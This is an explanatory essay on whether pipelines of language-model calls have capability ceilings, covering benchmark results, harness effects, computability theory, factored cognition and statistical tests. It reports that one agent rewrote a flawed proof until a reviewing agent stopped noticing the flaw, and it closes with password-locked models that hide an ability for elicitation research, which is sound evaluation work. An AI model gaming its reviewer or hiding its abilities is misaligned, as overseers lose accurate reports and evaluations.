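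The Olympiad pipeline is the strongest case for elicitation. One call writes a proof, another tries to improve it, and a third looks for errors as a strict grader would. The model then revises and rechecks the proof until it passes five checks or the program ends the attempt. The same model does every job, without web search, code or other tools, and the prompts contain nothing about the particular problem. Each attempt is a single thread, so the gain can't come from dividing the task among threads or passing messages between them.

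According to Huang and Yang, one call wasn't enough because Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per call and nearly always used them all on the first draft. The second call gave it up to another 32,768 tokens to continue.

In early runs, the designers supplied part of the solution to two of the problems by hinting that the models should use induction on one and analytic geometry on the other. They later removed the hints, changed nothing else and still got correct proofs, though the runs took more computation. This is good evidence that the models could find the approach themselves.

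The Olympiad scores without the pipeline come from an independent evaluation by MathArena, in which each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and chose its best one for human grading. That is a demanding baseline, but the pipeline may have used far more computation, since Huang and Yang say only that they ran their procedure "some number of times". The 94.5% on the university contest is especially credible because MathArena ran the pipeline itself, and the contest took place after Huang and Yang had published their code. None of the three models solved the sixth Olympiad problem. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) reports another pipeline of this general kind that solved the same five problems but not the sixth.

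The AI co-mathematician provides stronger evidence of an ability that belongs to the system. A coordinating agent divides a project among other agents that search the literature, write and run code, attempt proofs and review one another's work. On one problem about geometric tilings, the system reduced the core of the question to a logic puzzle and ran a standard solver on it. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Deep Think, each in a single call, tried a purely theoretical solution and failed. The designers had supplied general tools and a place to keep files, but the agents worked out how to use them on this problem.

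Epoch AI's staff entered the FrontierMath problems themselves, so the developers never saw them. The co-mathematician solved 23 of 48 (48%), including three that no previously tested system had solved. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 19% is not directly comparable, because it comes from Epoch's standard set-up, which provides Python but limits the number of tokens. The co-mathematician had its own tools, up to 48 hours per problem and no token limit, and it could call Deep Think, a stronger system. On a separate set of 100 problems it also beat a single call to Deep Think, so access to Deep Think probably does not fully explain its higher score.

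The system's internal reviews were not fully reliable. According to Zheng and colleagues, an agent that could not repair a flawed argument sometimes kept rewriting it until the reviewing agent no longer detected the flaw. FrontierMath avoids this problem because its answers can be checked outside the system.

Land's system allows a more direct analysis because he published every candidate answer from one of his runs. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 produced up to 29 answers per puzzle, some from a text version of the puzzle, some from an image and some by writing code. Three further calls to GPT-5.2 then read all the answers and their reasoning, and the system combined their choices into the two guesses that the benchmark allows.

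The run covered 167 test grids. At least one candidate was right on 144 of them, and the system solved 128. Submitting the two most common answers would have solved 120, so most of the successes required only generating many answers and taking a vote. The judging calls added seven by choosing a correct answer that was less common than the wrong ones. On one grid, 20 candidates gave one of two wrong answers and only one candidate was right, but the judging calls still included the right answer among the guesses.

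In 127 of the 128 successes, a single call had already produced the right answer. On the remaining grid, every candidate was wrong, and a judging call assembled the solution from the correct parts of several. This is the best evidence here of an ability that only the system had, although a single model might also have solved that grid with a few more attempts.

GPT-5.2 alone may not have had all the abilities the system showed. Of the 130 grids for which all 29 candidates ran, 6 were solvable only from the image, 7 only by writing code and 2 only from the text. The system drew on three models and on Land's choices about how to present the puzzles. It also cost $38.99 per puzzle in the official test, about twenty times as much as GPT-5.2 alone, although failed requests to the models probably accounted for part of the cost.

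### Pipelines as forecasts

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, announced Land's score on 3 February 2026. Nine days later, an upgraded version of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6%. The co-mathematician's 48% dates from May 2026. In September, OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems (rounded to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). In these cases, the pipeline's score could be read as a preview of what a single model would do a few weeks or months later.

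The length of that lead depends on which dates one compares. Land submitted his system on 15 December 2025, so Deep Think passed it 59 days after submission, not nine. For FrontierMath, the relevant date is when a single model first matched 48%, which may have been well before September. The corrected set also has fewer problems than the one the co-mathematician was tested on. Deep Think may itself run several threads, which would make it a pipeline too.

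A more serious problem is that these cases stand out because a model overtook the pipeline, so they don't show how many pipelines are still ahead. Scores on these benchmarks were also rising quickly. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by a mathematician who wrote problems for Tier 4, reports that models were expected to stay below 5% on the easier tiers for years but reached 10 to 25% within months. When progress is that fast, models will soon overtake almost any record, whether or not pipelines show anything about future models.

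The Olympiad result doesn't fit the pattern. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their unreleased models had solved five of the six problems at the same contest, so Huang and Yang's pipeline let public models match what unreleased ones could already do.

In a proper test, researchers would list every pipeline record on a fixed set of benchmarks as it appeared, including the ones that nobody has matched. They would then note when a single call first reached each score on a stated budget, and check whether the pipelines predicted those dates better than a simple extrapolation from earlier models did.

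Elicited abilities are probably the best candidates for forecasting, because training can turn an answer that a model occasionally finds into one it usually finds. There is less reason to expect a model to acquire a plan that an expert wrote for one task. Land expects the gap between a pipeline and its best component to narrow as models improve. The investor task would be useful for checking this, because its creators can generate new problems from recent share prices that no model has seen in training.

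### One model, two scores

Measuring a model without a pipeline still requires software around it, and that software can change the score a great deal. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games with no instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. A model needs many calls to finish a game, so a program called a harness has to select what each call receives from the previous ones.

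ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard (%) | Score, Provider Adapter (%) | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
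|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

ARC Prize reported the best score for each harness on the same day, 62.7% with the first and 99.9% with the second. The scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is just as clear at equal effort. Astra scored higher with the second harness at no reasoning effort than with the first at maximum effort, and the better results also cost less.

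The difference lies mainly in what each harness passes from one call to the next. Neither harness gives the model a hint about the games, so the gain looks like elicitation. Astra could apparently work out the rules, but it did much worse when it lost its earlier reasoning. But a model can't preserve its reasoning between calls without software to store it and feed it back, so the 99.9% and the 62.7% are both results for Astra and its harness together.

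OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the history once it exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in this result because it sells the interface that offers these settings, but ARC Prize's measurements of Astra are consistent with it.

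Comparisons between models can be badly misleading when the harness changes too. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra's best score was 62.7%, a smaller but still very large improvement.

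ARC Prize considers both harnesses useful because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under the same conditions and requires each one to select what information to keep. The Provider Adapter harness measures how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that removes this reasoning from every company's models may handicap some more than others.

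ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict where the guards would move. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the people who set the human baseline had no such tools.

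## What a ceiling is, and whether pipelines have one in principle

Anyone who had seen only GPT-6 Astra's scores with the Standard harness would have badly underestimated how well it could do on ARC-AGI-3. A score can stop improving for several quite different reasons, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

### Four limits that look alike

| What holds the score back | What would raise it | Example |
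|---|---|---|
| The model: no call can do a certain step, and the step does not split into easier ones | A more capable model | No certain case |
| The design: the arrangement loses or wastes what the calls produce | A different arrangement | A small Llama model's vote levelled off at 45% on MATH, although 88% of the problems had at least one correct answer |
| The budget: the calls run out of attempts, tokens or time | More of whatever ran out | Gemini 2.5 Pro used all its thinking tokens on the first draft of an Olympiad proof |
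| Elicitation: the model could do better with other prompts or settings | Better prompts or settings | GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games when OpenAI changed two settings |

The first row has no example because it is hard to prove that a step can't be split. Failing to find a way to split it is only weak evidence that none exists. The Pythia models, for example, solved none of the CodeContests problems in 10,000 tries. That may be a limit of the models, or they might have solved one with a hundred times as many tries or a better way of dividing the problem.

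The word "ceiling" needs a list of the changes that count as allowed. For a model M and a set A of allowed designs, prompts and budgets, the ceiling is the highest score that any of them reaches:

C(M, A) = max over d in A of score(M, d).

Allowing more changes can raise the ceiling but never lower it. For the small Llama model, the ceiling is about 45% if the only allowed change is adding votes, and at least 88% if a perfect selector may choose among 256 attempts. Both figures are correct, but if two people each quote a different one without saying which changes they allowed, they will seem to disagree about the model.

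Whether a score is a ceiling depends on which changes are allowed. If nothing may change, every score is a ceiling, but very little is one if the model can be replaced. Whether pipelines have a ceiling in principle is a question about a fixed model used with any prompts, any arrangement of calls and any budget.

### What one pass can compute

Theorists have proved several results about what a fixed model can compute. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text through a fixed number of layers. One pass through the layers produces one token, so a call that writes 1,000 tokens takes about 1,000 passes. A longer text increases the work done in parallel within each pass, but not the number of consecutive steps.

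Computer scientists compare such a pass to a circuit of fixed depth. The class TC⁰ contains the problems these circuits can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, if the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proofs assume that the precision of the transformer's arithmetic grows with the logarithm of the input length. With fixed precision, the transformer is limited to a smaller class, whose circuits have no majority gates.

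Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a text lists n swaps of the cups. Following the ball takes one easy step per swap, but a single pass has the same number of steps whatever n is. Tracking the ball is a case of simulating a finite-state machine, which reads symbols one at a time and remembers only which of a few states it is in. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023), a transformer that answers immediately can't simulate every such machine at every input length. It also can't always decide whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. Both claims depend on unproven conjectures that most theorists believe.

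The limit changes if the model writes intermediate tokens and reads them back. In the cup problem, it can write down the ball's position after each swap. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps for different numbers of intermediate tokens.

| Tokens written before the answer, for an input of length n | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| About log n | Little or nothing new |
| About n | Simulating any finite-state machine, including the one for the cups |
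| About n² | Deciding whether a route exists in a network of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps no greater than some power of n |

Their general result for t(n) intermediate tokens is

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME*(t(n)² + n²),

where CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems a transformer can solve with that many tokens and TIME is the set that a simple computer can solve in that many steps. The asterisk means that the bound ignores logarithmic factors. A model can therefore match a computer step for step by writing one token per step, and t tokens can't achieve more than a computer could in roughly t² + n² steps.

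According to these theorems, suitable parameters exist, but training may never find them. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions also use an idealized form of attention and a slightly modified network. The impossibility results apply to inputs of unlimited length, so they don't rule out a real model following ten swaps in a single pass. Kolaitis and Sengupta call the connection between such results and trained models a central challenge for the field.

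A single call that writes out its reasoning can already compute more than one forward pass allows. In theory, a pipeline adds something new only when the reasoning no longer fits in one context window.

### A loop with a memory

Only finitely many texts fit in a context window, so a model that always gives the same output for the same text is no more powerful than a very large finite-state machine. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) showed that an external memory removes this limit.

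He used a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a finite set of states and an unlimited tape of symbols. At each step it reads one symbol, and its rules determine what to write in that symbol's place, whether to move left or right, and which state comes next. A universal Turing machine can run any program encoded on its tape.

Schuurmans had Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B apply the rules of a universal machine with 15 states and two symbols. A short program fetched the prompt for the current state from memory, inserted the current symbol and sent the result to the model. It then extracted the instructions from the model's reply by simple pattern matching and updated the memory. In one state the symbol makes no difference, so there were 29 cases to check. With the randomness turned off, the model got all 29 right. Every possible run consists of these cases, so the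 system can carry out any computation if it has enough memory and time.

*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) removed the pattern-matching program, which critics could say was doing part of the computation. Gemini 1.5 Pro read a long string through a window that moved forward one symbol at a time, and its output was added to the end of the string. With one system prompt, the model correctly applied all 2,027 rules needed for a universal machine. Something outside the model still had to store the string and move the window.

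The proofs require very little of the model. A table with 29 rows could replace Flan-U-PaLM in Schuurmans's loop without making the loop any less universal. Schuurmans reports that some other models failed, and that he could not get reliable results from "if/then/otherwise" instructions, so he rewrote them all without the "otherwise". A model that has trouble with an ordinary conditional can still be part of a universal computer, because the computational power comes mostly from the loop and the memory.

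### Failures to combine known steps

Experiments from the same period found that models could often do each step of a procedure and still get the whole procedure wrong. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and a problem of choosing numbers from a list. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and accuracy fell towards zero as the problems grew.

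Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it was trained on and failed on larger ones, even when the training examples showed every step. Some partly correct answers came from shortcuts. For example, the last digit of 347 × 218 depends only on 7 × 8, so a model can get it right without doing the rest of the multiplication. They concluded that the models were matching pieces of calculations from their training data and had not learned a general method.

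In *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024) tested whether knowing the steps of a procedure makes the whole procedure easier to learn. In one of their tasks, the last two letters of each word point to the next word in a chain, and the model has to output the right-hand neighbour of each word it visits. They trained a 150-million-parameter Llama model from scratch on this task together with simpler tasks that covered its individual steps. The model needed about a million examples to learn the full task, roughly ten times as many as all the simpler tasks combined. Learning the steps did not significantly speed up learning the full task. A small search program with the steps built in learned the full task from a single example.

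These earlier results are now mainly of historical interest. The multiplication experiment with gpt-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Opus's verified Heapsort and GPT-6 Astra's FrontierMath score show that later systems can combine many steps. But none of the three is a repeat of Dziri's or Thomm's tests under the original conditions, so they don't show how far a current model can multiply without tools, or how efficiently it learns to combine steps.

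*Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 correctly explained how to compare decimals and then claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Zhang attributes this to the architecture, in which he says explaining a procedure and carrying it out rely on separate pathways, and predicts that larger models will have the same fault. His analysis deliberately excludes tools and written-out reasoning, which he regards as ways around the fault rather than cures. Even if he is right, his claim is about what a model can do unaided, and a pipeline is one of the ways around the fault.

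### From universality to "no ceiling"

The argument from universality is that enough model calls can do anything a computer can do, because every computation consists of small steps and a model can do small steps. This tells us what pipelines can achieve only if the task has small steps, someone finds how to divide it into them, the model does each step reliably, and the calls don't take too much time or money.

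Universality supports only the claim that small steps exist, and only for tasks that someone can state as computations. Whether a new drug lowers blood pressure depends on what happens in patients' bodies, and rearranging model calls can't supply that fact without a trial or a record of one. Other tasks can be stated precisely but not solved. For example, no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop, so no pipeline can either.

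Reliability was easy to establish for Schuurmans's machine because there were only 29 cases to test. The steps of an ordinary pipeline vary too much for every case to be tested. Where the most common answer is wrong, voting can't help, and the step needs a checker, a better prompt or further division. Schuurmans divided the step further when he rewrote the conditionals. He understood it well enough to simplify it, which the model had not done itself.

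Finding a way to divide a problem is harder than knowing that one exists. A proof that some program solves a problem doesn't supply the program. If a checker can recognize a correct answer, a pipeline could in principle try every possible text until one passes. A proof of 100 characters, drawn from a set of 50, is one of about 10¹⁷⁰ candidates. This method has no ceiling for problems with short, checkable answers, but it also works without a language model, so it shows nothing about what the model contributes.

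Much of what remains would take too long to run. If each step of a Turing machine takes one call and each call takes a second, a billion steps take 32 years, while an ordinary computer does a billion simple operations in about a second. Merrill and Sabharwal similarly note that their strongest result requires running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps, which is probably impractical.

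### Novices against a grandmaster

Suppose a team of chess novices plays a grandmaster. Each novice knows the rules, studies the position for ten minutes, leaves a note for the next novice, and never returns. Whether the team can win depends on what it is allowed to do.

With an unlimited supply of novices, the team could look ahead through every line of play. A typical position has around 30 legal moves, so looking ahead five moves by each side means examining about 30¹⁰, or 590 trillion, positions. Although each step is easy, the plan is useless because, with each novice examining ten positions, choosing a single move would take more than 7,000 times the world's population.

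Alternatively, the novices could follow the written instructions of a strong chess program by hand. They could eventually play very well, but most of the credit would belong to whoever wrote the program. Many successful pipelines get part of their ability this way.

A team with neither astronomical numbers nor a program would have to discover good strategy and put it in notes that a newcomer can absorb in ten minutes. Chess books preserve centuries of discoveries, but readers take years to turn them into skill. If some of that skill can't be written down in a form a novice can use immediately, passing notes will not bring the team to grandmaster level. The comparison understates what language models can do, because a single call often starts with expert knowledge. But like the novices, calls learn nothing permanent from one another.

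### The dispute over factored cognition

Researchers argued about whether pipelines have a ceiling in principle years before anyone built large ones. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), proposed an idealized arrangement called HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"). In HCH, a person answers a question with help from copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies.

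Ought's thought experiment gives each person 100 assistants and 15 minutes to work. With these figures, three levels of assistants make about a million people, who together work for some 250,000 hours, or about 126 working years. Christiano and Ought hoped that such a tree of people could do much of what one person could do with a very long time to think. Each small contribution would also be a training example, so a model could learn to imitate the people and then replace them in a larger tree.

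Ought tried parts of this idea with people. In its Relay Programming experiment, participants took turns on mathematical programming puzzles, working for about ten minutes each and leaving notes for the next person. The early results were discouraging for harder puzzles. Explaining a half-finished idea can take longer than ten minutes, and a newcomer may do better to ignore the notes and start again. If a five-hour puzzle took fifty times as long in this form, it would need 1,500 participants at ten minutes each. However, ten minutes was a severe limit, and the participants had little chance to develop shared methods. Ought also seems to have chosen difficult cases to find where the idea would fail.

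Ought presented work in June 2019 and January 2020 that focused on evaluation. In the later experiments, people evaluated structured arguments for claims about film reviews one step at a time. Evaluating arguments is a more modest goal than finding them, because people may be able to check an argument in pieces even when nobody could have found it that way.

Critics of factored cognition draw on experience with real organizations. Ten engineers can design something none of them could design alone, but they do it by constantly explaining things to one another until their knowledge overlaps. The easiest way to solve a problem with a laser may be to change an algorithm, and only someone who understands both will notice. Replacing the ten engineers with a hundred who each work a tenth of the time would probably ruin the project. Critics also worry that a large tree would favour persuasive messages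 over true ones, because people pass the persuasive ones upwards.

Defenders reply that human organizations are a poor guide. Copies of one agent have no rival careers to protect, and once someone has designed a good procedure for working together, it takes almost no effort to give it to every copy. Critics answer that even small companies whose members share a goal have trouble coordinating, because finding out what others know and need is difficult in itself.

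Experiments with language models give the critics some support. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's hidden-profile test, copies of one small model failed to pool their facts although they had no reason to compete, so identical members and a shared goal aren't enough to ensure that a group pools its information. MAKER supports the defenders on one kind of task, where each note could contain everything the next call needed.

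The two sides are also setting different standards. A general method for supervising AI works only if nearly every important problem divides well into parts, and a single exception could make it fail, while an engineer only needs the task at hand to divide well. Assembly lines prove that some valuable work does, but no number of such examples would prove that nearly every important problem does.

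### Could short-lived thinkers match Ramanujan?

*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* presents a hard case for this kind of division. Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician, produced nearly 3,900 results, often without being able to say where they came from. According to the post, explicit reasoning in small pieces probably could not reproduce his intuition, though it could check his results.

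One of its examples shows the difference. A street has houses numbered from 1 to n, with n between 50 and 500, and the house numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as those to its right. This means that

x² = n(n + 1)/2.

A team of short-lived thinkers could test each possible n and find that n = 288 and x = 204. Ramanujan answered at once with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that gave the solutions to the whole class of problems. Testing 450 cases doesn't lead to that continued fraction, and it isn't obvious which small questions would.

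A reply to *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* suggests that the tree could work out how a reasoner like Ramanujan thinks and then imitate the method. But understanding a tangled process may take far more effort than running it, perhaps more than any fixed power of that effort. Another comment questions whether Ramanujan's thinking was so unusual, and argues that anyone who could imitate today's best mathematicians could probably imitate him too.

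That comment changes what each member of the tree can do. If one call can already produce the relevant intuition, the pipeline only has to identify and use it. Otherwise, the pipeline must build it from smaller parts, and nobody knows whether that is always possible with a reasonable amount of computation. Ramanujan's insight is therefore a plausible but unproven example of an indivisible step.

### The collapse on the Towers of Hanoi

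The same disagreement reached a wide audience in 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models puzzles of adjustable length and asked for the complete list of moves. The failures mentioned earlier, beyond about eight disks on the Towers of Hanoi, come from these tests. The models still failed when the prompt supplied a method. The researchers took these results as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

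If a model gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi wrong 1% of the time, whatever the length of the puzzle, the share of puzzles it solves can still drop suddenly as disks are added, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

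The invented error rate reproduces the general shape of the collapse. It also fits the finding that giving the models the method didn't help, since knowing a method doesn't prevent mistakes in carrying it out. It does not explain another of Apple's findings, that the models wrote less reasoning on the hardest puzzles, where one would expect them to need more.

Critics of the paper pointed out that the solutions to the longest puzzles exceeded the models' output limits. At ten tokens per move, the solution for 15 disks takes about 330,000 tokens. But the solution for eight disks takes only about 2,600, so the limit can't easily explain why the failures began with so few disks, even if a model writes out the moves in both its reasoning and its answer. Critics also noted that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because the boat was too small, and that the test counted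 the models as failing them.

Another reply, by Opus and Lawsen, let models write a program that generates the moves. The program stays short however many disks there are. According to Zhang, models did better this way than when they listed the moves. Opus and Lawsen used the result to dispute Apple's conclusion, while Zhang cites it as evidence that models can describe a procedure but need another system to execute it. Both readings fit the result, and they differ on whether running code is an allowed change. The puzzle is also famous, so a model may reproduce the program from its training data.

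MAKER's later success with 20 disks shows that the collapse wasn't a ceiling for systems built from language models, and that no individual move was too hard for them. It doesn't refute Apple's result about a single call, because MAKER's calls never had to keep a long solution in one context. It also doesn't show whether models can find a method for an unfamiliar puzzle, since MAKER's designers supplied the method. A stronger test would use a new puzzle with no published solution and require the models to work out both the method and how to divide the work into steps.

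## Tests that tell a ceiling from a practical limit

It is possible to find out why a particular pipeline has stopped improving without settling whether pipelines have a ceiling in principle. The model, the design, the budget or poor elicitation may be limiting the score, and four kinds of test help to tell which. Each test changes one thing and keeps the rest of the pipeline the same. If the score rises, that thing was at least part of the limit. If the score doesn't rise, the result is less informative, because a larger change of the same kind might still have worked.

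### Ten times the budget

One test is to run the pipeline on the same problems with ten times as many attempts or tokens, and plot coverage (whether any attempt is right) and final accuracy (whether the delivered answer is right) separately. If both rise, the budget was the limit. If only coverage rises, the calls are producing correct answers that the selector fails to pick, as Brown and colleagues found on MATH. If neither rises, more of the same resource probably won't help.

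Rising coverage can mislead when answers are easy to guess. A large experiment at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, showed that flat curves can mislead too. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks. The models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and the software summarized the earlier history whenever it grew past 130,000 tokens.

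| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

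TerminalBench's budget grew by little more than a third, so its small gain is not evidence of a plateau. At that pace, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points. HealthBench gained less from a budget more than 600 times as large, so its score really was flat.

To compare curves fairly, McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope at the largest budget B. With y(B) for the score at that budget, the slope is

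[y(B) − y(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2,

in points per tenfold increase. They call a curve flat if the slope is below 1, which means that the last doubling of the budget added less than 0.3 points. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, one attempt is worth 0.2 points. One late success therefore leaves the curve "flat" and two make it "rising", so the verdict on a single model can depend on one run.

A curve may also flatten for reasons unrelated to the model. Turn limits, timeouts and poor summaries of earlier work can all stop progress, and checking how the failed runs ended can show whether they did. The curve may also flatten because little of the benchmark is left to complete. On The Last Ones, a simulated network attack with 32 milestones, both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview levelled off. Sonnet apparently could not get any further, whereas Mythos had already completed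 most of the milestones.

These curves score a model by its best submission, even when nobody told it which one that was, so they measure something closer to coverage than to what a user would get. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then revised it into a worse one.

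### Correct answers for one stage

One test for a pipeline with several stages is to replace one stage's output with correct answers and run the rest as before. If three stages succeed 95%, 60% and 90% of the time, the whole pipeline succeeds 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.90 = 51% of the time.

| Stage replaced with correct answers | Whole pipeline succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| First | 54% |
| Second | 86% |
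| Third | 57% |

Improving the second stage is the best use of an engineer's time. The 86% is the most that any improvement to that stage could achieve.

The multiplication assumes that all three stages must succeed and that their failures are independent, but a hard problem often causes failures at several stages. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, the pipeline would succeed 60% of the time, or 90% with a perfect second stage. If they never overlapped, the figures would be 45% and 85%. The second stage is the main limit in every case, but the gain from perfecting it depends on the overlap, so running the test is more reliable than multiplying.

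The test can mislead if the replacement contains more than the stage was supposed to produce. An expert's list of relevant passages may be so well organized that it hints at the conclusion, so the later stages do better than they would with any list a model could write. The test also shows which stage is weak but not why. A stage that succeeds 60% of the time may be beyond the model's ability or may just have a bad prompt.

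McFadyen and colleagues ran something close to this test by replacing the model's judgement of its own answers in half of their runs. In those runs, the software told the model whether each submitted answer was correct. In the other half, it said only that it had saved the answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with the feedback and 9.3 points without it, so poor self-checking was a large part of the limit. Some of the difference may come from successful guessing, since a model that learns one short answer is wrong can try another. The feedback helped slightly on SWE-Bench Pro and made no significant difference to success on the other three benchmarks.

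### Shorter contexts and smaller parts

A tester can check whether context load is the problem by giving a call only the text it needs for its step, or by splitting the step into smaller ones. If accuracy rises, the earlier score was a practical limit. If accuracy falls, the new arrangement has probably left out something the call needed, and the handoff should be checked.

If shortening the prompt raises accuracy, length wasn't necessarily the problem. Selecting the relevant text does part of the task, and splitting a step usually means using more tokens on it, so either could explain the rise. A simple control is to pad the shortened prompt with irrelevant text to its original length. If accuracy drops again, length was the cause. Even then, there may be a simpler remedy than splitting the step. In Anchan and Sen's arithmetic test, repeating one formatting instruction that the model failed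 to follow might have been enough.

If smaller parts don't help, the extra handoffs may be cancelling the gain from shorter contexts. An intermediate size may work best, as in the ledger example, so it is worth trying several.

### Another design, another model, a little training

Another test is to have an expert redesign the pipeline while keeping the same model. In the investor task, this helped GPT-5 greatly but not GPT-4o. Jwalapuram and colleagues attribute the failure to GPT-4o's limited reasoning, but one failed design shows only that this way of dividing the task was not enough for GPT-4o. A successful redesign is also hard to interpret, because the expert may have supplied the ability the model lacked.

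Putting a stronger model into one stage at a time shows where better models would help. The comparison can go wrong because the prompts were written for the old model. A stronger model may fail only because it returns its answer in a format the next stage can't read.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, often on examples of the task. If a handful of examples produces a large improvement, the model almost certainly had the ability already, because so few examples can't teach a skill like programming, but if it takes a million, the training may have taught the ability. There is no sharp line between these cases, and the same problem arises with prompts. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't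 itself provide the ability. By this standard, it is reasonable to ask a model to translate French words as a professional would, but not to give it a French–English dictionary.

### What a hundred failures rule out

Suppose a model has failed a task in 100 independent attempts. Its true success rate p could still be above zero. The largest rate that would produce 100 straight failures at least 5% of the time satisfies

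(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 3%. That sounds negligible, but a pipeline with a perfect verifier needs only one success. With 100 new attempts at a rate of 3%, it would succeed 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ = 95% of the time. The evidence that the model can't do the task is therefore compatible, just barely, with a pipeline that nearly always does it.

A model with a 3% success rate would be unlucky to fail 100 times in a row, but one with a 0.7% success rate has about an even chance of doing so. Given 1,000 attempts and a perfect verifier, the second model would have a 99.9% chance of solving the task.

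As a rule of thumb, if a model fails all n attempts at a problem, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 straight failures. The Pythia models failed all 10,000 attempts at each CodeContests problem, so the upper bound for each problem is about 0.03%.

The bound accounts only for bad luck with one particular set-up. If a bug cuts off half of the instructions, the model may fail a million times, and the bound will be tiny but won't apply to how the model would do with the full instructions. The bound also means something different when the attempts are at 100 different tasks, because an average success rate of 3% could then mean that the model always succeeds on three tasks in every hundred.

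METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, offers an example protocol for evaluators who need to be 95% confident that a model's score is below some threshold. It recommends that they repeat the whole set of tasks until the 95% interval lies below the threshold, and otherwise treat the model as being above it. The interval needs a correction because evaluators who check after every round have several chances to stop on an unusually low score. AISI has since released optstop, a tool that continues testing where estimates are highly uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough.

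### Models with a hidden ability

To measure how well an elicitation method works, researchers need a model whose true ability they know. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. In the programming test, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters imitated Pythia-1B, which is very bad at programming. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password.

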